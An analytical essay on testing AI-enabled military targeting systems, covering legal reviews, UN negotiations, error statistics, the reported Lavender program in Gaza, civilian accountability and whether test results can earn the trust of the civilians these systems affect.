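Other governments think existing law is enough if states apply it carefully. Russia takes this view, and the United States prefers voluntary norms, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Buchan argues for review, saying that lawyers can turn test results into practical instructions for commanders. He accepts that lawyers may sometimes have to forbid a weapon because its developers cannot show that it is predictable.

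Relying on Article 36 legal reviews could work well for a narrow system and a diligent state. The ICRC itself expects a rigorous review to produce many of the limits it wants in a treaty. But few countries are known to carry out these reviews, most of the results are secret, and states disagree about what the existing rules require. Testing also cannot show very low error rates within a practical time, and deception and jamming make a weapon less reliable in war than on a test range. A state could therefore comply fully with Article 36 and still have weak evidence about the failures that matter most.

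A more ambitious argument is that well-tested weapons could reduce civilian harm. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that a machine need not shoot first to protect itself and does not act out of fear or anger. The United States told the UN's expert group in 2018 that autonomy could help forces strike more accurately and so spare civilians. Past accidents offer evidence for and against this argument. The combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but the crew took it for a hostile fighter and shot it down. In the Patriot cases, the software misidentified two friendly aircraft.

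To settle the question for a particular weapon, testers would have to compare it with the soldiers it replaces. Suppose soldiers wrongly strike a civilian vehicle in four of every 100 attacks, and the weapon does so in two. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference, testers would need about 1,140 independent simulated attacks by each. Running that many is practical, but the result would depend on how realistic the simulation was. There seems to be no published comparison of this kind for an AI-enabled weapon.

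Even if the system clearly outperformed soldiers in the test, it might not reduce deaths, because a faster system may be used more. Soldiers with a 4% error rate would hit four civilian vehicles in 100 attacks. A system with a 2% error rate would hit six if it made 300 attacks in the same period. A forecast of civilian harm therefore has to multiply the error rate by the expected number of attacks, which depends on orders and tactics rather than the model.

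### What states have promised

The US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, published in its current form in November 2023, covers a wide range of military AI. The more than 50 states that have endorsed it say they should test systems rigorously within well-defined uses and throughout their lives, and monitor those that continue to learn. The declaration is not binding and sets no thresholds. A legal review need not consider it, because Article 36, as Buchan notes, concerns legal obligations and not principles of responsible AI.

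Around 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed the Blueprint for Action at the 2024 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in Seoul. The Blueprint is voluntary and encourages testing, legal review and human involvement. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the follow-up document, which again included robust testing. The United States and China did not sign.

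The UN talks, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, concern only weapons. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the convention's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons, would prohibit using such weapons if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. This is close to the ICRC's first prohibition, but it applies to use in particular circumstances and does not specify how a state would prove that it can anticipate the effects. Under the draft, states should also conduct legal reviews, review significant changes to how a weapon finds and attacks targets, and test weapons with realistic simulations of their use.

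Negotiators then weakened the draft. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of a session on 3 September, the chair deleted a paragraph that told states not to make or acquire weapons they could not use lawfully. Some delegations had objected that "shall" sounded like a treaty, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken existing duties. The group adopted its report by consensus the next day, according to its chair's later remarks in another United Nations transcript. A third United Nations transcript records Turkey's statement that the references to human judgement and control set no new legal standards. The ICRC (2026) had called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, but wanted it to include the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people and its proposed limit on types of target.

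On 21 November 2026 the convention's member states gave the experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, and postponed deciding whether it will be binding. Jurist attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to opposition from the United States and Russia. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, says Russia blocked formal negotiations. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward", but the ICRC regretted it.

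The experts' draft covers only autonomous weapons. If the final text keeps that limit, it will not apply to the vehicle detector, even when a commander orders a strike because of one of its detections.

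## Do test results give the people affected reason to trust the system?

The Pentagon says it hopes to build confidence among its troops and the American public, but this leaves out the farmer who drives a surplus army truck through the brigade's district. He did not ask for the detector and will never see its screen, but one of its mistakes could kill him. Even if he read an excellent test report, he would still have to decide whether it gave him reason to trust anyone.

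### Relying on a system and trusting the people who use it

The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust means depending on another person's good will, so that person can betray it. If someone has poisoned food at the local shop, people with nowhere else to buy food may keep shopping there because they count on new security guards to scare off the poisoner. They rely on the shop without trusting it. Kant's neighbours likewise relied on his daily walk to tell the time, and if he had slept in, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them.

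A detector has no good will, so on this account people can rely on it but can trust or distrust only the brigade that uses it. Baier goes on to define trust as reliance on others' competence and willingness to look after something one cares about. Test results are evidence of competence, but they provide almost no evidence of what the brigade is willing to do for the farmer.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures and in later talks that people should trust only those who are trustworthy, so it is a mistake to aim simply for more trust. To judge who is trustworthy, people need evidence they can assess that someone is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. She also doubted that trust always requires good will. A patient can trust a doctor who finds him irritating if he has reason to think the doctor will treat him properly anyway. On her view, the farmer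 could trust the brigade without believing that it cares about him, if he knew that it keeps to its rules even when doing so is inconvenient.

Baier also points out that people under a coercive system often have to leave what they value vulnerable to those in power, and so act as if they trusted them. The farmer still drives to market under the drone because his onions will rot otherwise, so his driving there is not a sign of trust.

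### A civilian, a soldier and a detainee

| Person | What a test could tell them | What they would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer in the district | How often the detector flags trucks like his | What the brigade does before it acts on a flag |
| Soldier near an air defence battery | How often it misses missiles and how often it mistakes friendly aircraft for them | Whether the crew has trained for the conditions of this war |
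| Detainee whom face recognition has matched to a suspect | How often the software matches the wrong person | Whether anyone will review the match and release him |

Soldiers have the most to gain from test results. They can usually assume that their commanders want them alive, so the main question is competence. A system can get them killed by failing to engage a threat or by firing on its own side. In *Developing AI Trust*, written for military testers, Razin and Alexander (2024) recall that 28 American soldiers died in a barracks in Saudi Arabia in 1991 when a Patriot battery failed to engage an incoming missile. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, in which Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, testers had used a few live intercepts of aircraft, tens of passes by real aircraft and hundreds of simulated flight paths. Friendly aircraft then flew tens of thousands of missions, many with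 features that none of those tests had included. A soldier or pilot who saw those numbers in advance would have had good reason to worry.

Detainees are in the weakest position. In Global Voices' *Automated surveillance, targeted killings, and AI warfare in Gaza* (2025), the legal scholar Khalil Dewan describes how Israeli forces held Palestinians between two large structures at an evacuation corridor and scanned their faces before letting them move on, while shelling continued. Dewan gives no error rate for the scans. If such software wrongly matched one in 1,000 innocent people, it would pick out about 20 if 20,000 passed through. Better software might reduce that to ten, but those ten would still need a chance to show that they were not the people on the list, and someone with the power to release them.

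### Who sets the requirements

Suppose the detector's developer offers the brigade two settings. Among 100 military and 900 civilian vehicles, the sensitive setting misses five military vehicles and flags 45 civilian ones. The cautious setting misses 15 and flags nine. To choose, the brigade has to decide how bad a false flag is compared with a missed military vehicle. If *w* is the cost of a false flag and a miss costs 1, the totals are:

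sensitive setting: 5 + 45*w*

cautious setting: 15 + 9*w*

They are equal when *w* is about 0.28. The brigade might reasonably set *w* at 0.1, because a missed pickup could kill its soldiers and an operator will probably catch most false flags. It would then choose the sensitive setting. The farmer would set *w* far higher and choose the cautious one. Testers can show that the detector meets either requirement, but nobody asked the farmer which one to test.

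Civilians in a war zone cannot sit on a requirements board, but a programme could ask aid workers or interpreters what farmers there drive. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) recommends that states explain in their military doctrine how they will maintain the standard of civilian protection when they use AI. If the brigade had to publish its value of *w*, or just defend it to a lawyer, it would at least have to choose it deliberately.

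### Which errors the testers count

Suppose the brigade now uses the detector across a whole province. It flags 1,000 vehicles as military, and 50 of those flags are wrong, so its precision is 95 per cent. But 40 of the 50 errors fall among the 100 flags in one district, where many farmers drive surplus army trucks.

| | Flags | Wrong flags | Precision | Civilian vehicles | Share of civilian vehicles flagged |
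|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| That district | 100 | 40 | 60% | 2,000 | 2% |
| Rest of the province | 900 | 10 | 99% | 38,000 | 0.03% |
| Whole province | 1,000 | 50 | 95% | 40,000 | 0.13% |

The 95 per cent figure is correct, and it is useful to a general judging how far to believe a typical flag. But it badly misleads anyone who lives in the district, where four flags in ten are wrong. Precision also measures only how likely a flagged vehicle is to be military, while the farmer wants to know how likely the detector is to flag a civilian vehicle like his. The detector is about 76 times as likely to do so in his district as elsewhere.

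Testers can find this pattern if they record where each flag occurred and think to split the results by district. A random sample of 300 flags would include about 30 from the district, of which about 12 would be wrong. That is enough to show a serious problem, although the precision there could still be anywhere from about 41 to 77 per cent. In another province, the errors might depend on the time of day or on the cloth people use to cover their loads. The people who know which split matters are often people the testers never meet.

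### The reports about Lavender

The best-known case of an accuracy figure reportedly deciding how an armed force treated people comes from Gaza. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described a program that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and said that anyone above a threshold became a potential target.

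About two weeks into the war, according to these officers, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They found Lavender 90 per cent accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas, and the army then approved its sweeping use. At its peak it marked some 37,000 people. For suspected junior militants, the officers said, the remaining human check took about 20 seconds and only confirmed that the target was a man.

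The Israeli military denies this. In a statement The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it says it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and says analysts must independently examine every target.

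Neither account is easy to verify. Fortune (2024) notes that +972 shared its sources' accounts with the Guardian, and Ynetnews, an Israeli outlet, repeats the 90 per cent figure from the same reporting, so these articles do not independently confirm one another. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes a February 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, about a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". The organisation believes the tool was Lavender or one built on the same technology. The presentation is hard to reconcile with the military's blanket denial, but it does not show how officers chose targets in this war. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the military gives them access to its systems.

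If the check took place as reported, and Lavender was wrong about 30 people in a sample of 300, its error rate for people selected in the same way would be between 7 and 14 per cent. On a list of 37,000, that means roughly 2,500 to 5,200 mistakes. A commander or a judge could learn a lot from that estimate, but it would be of very little use to someone on the list, who would not know he was on it anyway.

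The meaning of the 90 per cent figure depends on what the checkers counted as correct. The magazine describes it both as accuracy about affiliation with Hamas and as the share who belonged to its military wing. These differ because many people work for Hamas's government without fighting. One source said that the training data included civil defence workers. If the checkers used the same loose definition, they could have counted a rescue worker as a correct identification. They could also have repeated Lavender's mistakes, for instance by relying on the same outdated record of who owned a phone.

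A senior officer told +972 that the threshold also changed, and that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". If the tested threshold selected 20,000 people with 90 per cent accuracy, and a lower one added 17,000 with 70 per cent accuracy, the list would contain 7,100 mistakes, almost twice the 3,700 expected if the whole list were 90 per cent accurate. The sources also said that mistakes affected particular groups, such as police officers, militants' relatives and people who used a phone that had once belonged to a militant. The error rate in those groups could be far above the average, as with the farmers' trucks.

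The accuracy of target selection also doesn't account for the other people killed in a strike. Two sources said that the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, while the military says that it assesses every strike individually. Suppose, using much smaller invented numbers, that 100 strikes on homes each kill the marked man and two relatives who are not fighters. At 90 per cent accuracy, 210 of the 300 dead are civilians, and perfect accuracy would reduce that only to 200. Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* cites Israeli military data indicating that 83 per cent of the Palestinians whom Israeli forces had killed in Gaza by May 2025 were civilians. That percentage covers all Israeli operations, so it does not measure Lavender's accuracy, but it shows how much harm an accuracy figure can omit.

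The most important disagreement is about what happened after Lavender produced a name. As with the detector and its operators, a system with the same measured accuracy can lead to few wrongful strikes or many, depending on how carefully people check its output. If analysts only check that the target is a man, they will miss nearly all the cases in which the system wrongly named a man.

### Who can see the results

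The farmer could not read the detector's test report. The Pentagon's withdrawn reports on major weapons would not have helped him much, since they are unlikely to cover software on a small drone. Restoring them would mainly help legislators, journalists and researchers in the United States.

Publication can also mislead. Razin and Alexander cite research suggesting that the appearance of transparency can increase people's trust, whether or not the information is real. A poster in the market giving the detector's precision as 95 per cent might reassure farmers in the district where it is 60 per cent. To meet O'Neill's standard, the brigade would have to publish how often the detector flags each common kind of civilian vehicle, who ran the tests, how many vehicles they used, and what a soldier must check before anyone acts on a flag.

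Armed forces have good reasons to keep some results secret. If the armed group reads that the detector misses trucks under netting, it will hide its trucks under netting. Baier accepts that people can properly trust their own security officials while knowing that those officials keep secrets from them. But the officials in her example are protecting the people they keep secrets from, whereas the brigade is mainly protecting its own soldiers and mission. She also proposes that a trust relationship is morally sound only if it would survive each side learning what the other relies on. If the brigade relies on the farmers not knowing that the detector confuses their trucks with the army's, any trust they have in the brigade fails that test.

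Secrecy is easier to justify for some test results than for others. An enemy could learn how to hide from a list of the detector's misses. False flags are usually less useful to an enemy, though it could swamp the operators with them by sending old trucks down every road. A brigade could therefore often publish false flag rates for common vehicles while keeping its list of misses secret.

For the rest, a cleared outsider could examine the secret results and publish only a conclusion. This would add more than a press release if the people affected had some reason to believe the outsider. An American audit office may satisfy Congress without convincing villagers who live under American drones. The Red Cross would be more credible in many places, and it already visits detainees and raises its concerns with governments in confidence. But it has no general right to inspect targeting software,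 and because it works in confidence, the villagers might never hear what it found.

Such access is rare in 2026. Human Rights Watch warned in June that militaries were deploying AI before anyone could test it reliably and independently to a common standard. It wants states to develop common testing and auditing practices, and to stop basing targeting decisions on AI until safeguards are in place. A moratorium would protect people from faults that tests miss, but it would also stop forces from using systems that perform better than the methods they replace.

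### Who answers for harm

Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, died in February 2024 when an American missile destroyed a car he was standing next to in al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border. US forces carried out 85 attacks in Iraq and Syria that night. Later that month, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that Project Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets.

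The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026), a joint investigation with the monitoring group Airwars, suggests that he is the first acknowledged civilian victim of an AI-assisted airstrike. Airwars (2026) says more cautiously that the investigation "appeared to" identify the first such case. Central Command replied that it had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described. It also said it had found no errors in the analysts' vetting or in the estimate of collateral damage. Even if that is true, nobody could say whether Maven had made a mistake without knowing whether it had suggested the target.

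Such records are easy to keep. If the brigade stores the detector's version, its output and the name of the person who approved each strike, investigators can compare what happened with what the tests predicted. Suppose the tests suggested that one strike in 100 would hit a civilian vehicle by mistake. The brigade would then expect about two such mistakes in 200 recorded strikes. If investigators confirmed nine, the brigade would know that the test results no longer hold, because the chance of nine or more at the tested rate is less than one in 1,000. Investigation therefore helps testers as well as families. It is much harder when several systems feed into one another, because each supplier can blame the one before. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, describes such chains in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*.

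Investigations also tend to find only what someone reports. When Central Command announced a strike on a senior al-Qaeda leader in Syria in May 2023, local rescue workers identified the dead man as a civilian who had been grazing his sheep. The military later concluded that they were right, according to CBS News' *U.S. military concludes airstrike in Syria last May killed a civilian*. If nobody nearby had been able to identify him and report his death, the strike might have stayed in the records as a success. The Intercept (2021) also describes an investigation by Airwars and several news organisations which found that European allies systematically failed to accept that they had harmed civilians, even when American assessors had said so.

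The al-Rawi family waited a long time for an answer. In late 2024 the US military accepted that the strike had "more likely than not" killed two civilians, and in July 2025 the Pentagon confirmed the death of one man. A US Air Force general signed a two-line letter of condolence. "We got nothing from them," the dead man's brother, Anmar, told the investigators. "Just misery." He says the family has received no compensation.

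Compensation can pay for a funeral or a destroyed truck, though it cannot replace a son. It also gives the family some evidence of whether the people who pay are trustworthy. O'Neill argued that people show they are trustworthy partly by making themselves vulnerable, as a shop does when it promises to take back faulty goods. An armed force that promises to pay for its mistakes accepts a financial cost if its test results turn out to be wrong. It would also have to estimate how many civilians it will harm in order to budget for those payments.

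American law excludes most claims for damages that arise abroad or from combat, so payments to foreign victims and their families are largely voluntary. The Pentagon adopted a plan in 2022 to reduce and respond to civilian harm, but in March 2025 American newspapers reported that it was preparing to close the offices responsible. In June 2026, Human Rights Watch was still calling for accessible ways for victims of military AI to obtain redress. In the Netherlands, researchers and civil society groups have sent the defence ministry a second set of 16 recommendations on transparency and accountability for civilian harm, according to Utrecht University.

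Legislatures can act for people who have no vote, but they tend to consider voters first. In the August 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, the two legislators defended independent testing mainly for the sake of troops' safety, readiness and taxpayers' money. Better testing for those reasons may still protect the farmer if the faults that endanger him also worry American soldiers. But a detector that flags too many old trucks might endanger him without worrying them.

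### What surveys and interviews have found

Most evidence about attitudes to military AI comes from people far from any fighting. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. Participants rated six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale. A defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention was the least popular in every country, but its average score was below the midpoint only in Britain, at 3.89.

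In the survey, people who thought AI was good for society in general were much more likely to support its military use. This belief was the strongest predictor of support, ahead of attitudes to military force. Few participants can have seen any evidence about how military systems perform, so their support probably reflects what they think of AI in ordinary life rather than a judgement on test results.

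Poll answers also depend heavily on the question asked. In a December 2018 poll in 26 countries, 61 per cent opposed lethal autonomous weapons and 22 per cent supported them, according to Human Rights Watch (2019), which coordinated the campaign that commissioned the poll. Gallup found in 2025 that 48 per cent of Americans opposed developing autonomous weapons and 39 per cent supported it, but 53 per cent would support it if other countries did it first. In a February 2026 poll of 1,976 American adults, 49 per cent wanted the United States to research AI-controlled weapons without deploying them and 21 per cent favoured deployment (ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026)).

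One experiment suggests that evidence about errors could influence the public. Researchers told people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China about the risks of autonomous weapons, including hitting the wrong target. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that this affected support in similar ways in all four countries, and that it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

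Most research on soldiers is about those who use a system's advice, such as the West Point cadets who judged aircraft with help from an AI. It provides little evidence about troops who are near a system but do not use it.

The largest gap concerns civilians in conflict areas. Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that their survey leaves out people in active war zones, including Ukraine. Nobody seems to have published a survey of civilians living under these systems on whether they trust the people who use them, or what evidence would change their minds. Journalists have collected testimony instead, most of it about drones in general. In *Militaries are drone-happy but populations are living in terror* (2026), a woman named Elena says a friend's son lay in bushes for about an hour on his way home from school while a drone circled low above him. The same article reports that many Palestinians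 in Gaza stay indoors because Israeli drones follow civilians.

These accounts cannot show how common such experiences are, but they suggest that testing the detector's accuracy would miss part of the harm. The boy would have been just as frightened if the drone had correctly classified him as a civilian, because he could not have known that it had.

### When trust is too much to ask

A defender of testing could reply that the farmer's safety matters more than his trust. If testers discover the problem with surplus trucks and the developer's retraining cuts the wrong flags in his district from 40 to ten, 30 fewer drivers are at risk, whatever they think of the brigade. That is a strong argument for testing, and the brigade should test without waiting for anyone's trust. Testing improves the farmer's chance of surviving, and if he knew about it, he would have a reason to fear the detector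 less.

It may also be unreasonable to expect trust from civilians on the other side. If the farmer's son fights for the armed group, a more accurate detector is bad news for the family. Baier accepts that with some enemies, even raising a white flag is too risky. But she observes that soldiers who surrender often trust their enemies to hold fire, and that people can trust someone with one thing while opposing them in everything else. The farmer might come to trust the brigade not to attack a truck it has reason to think is his, even if he wants the brigade to lose the war.

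The brigade's conduct would be better evidence for that than its test results. The brigade could give the district a phone number for reporting civilian vehicles that the drone keeps following, correct the detector's labels when a report proves accurate, and pay compensation when it hits the wrong truck. After a year, the farmer would know from his neighbours whether the brigade had kept its word. He might still never call the number, because the armed group could kill him for talking to the brigade.
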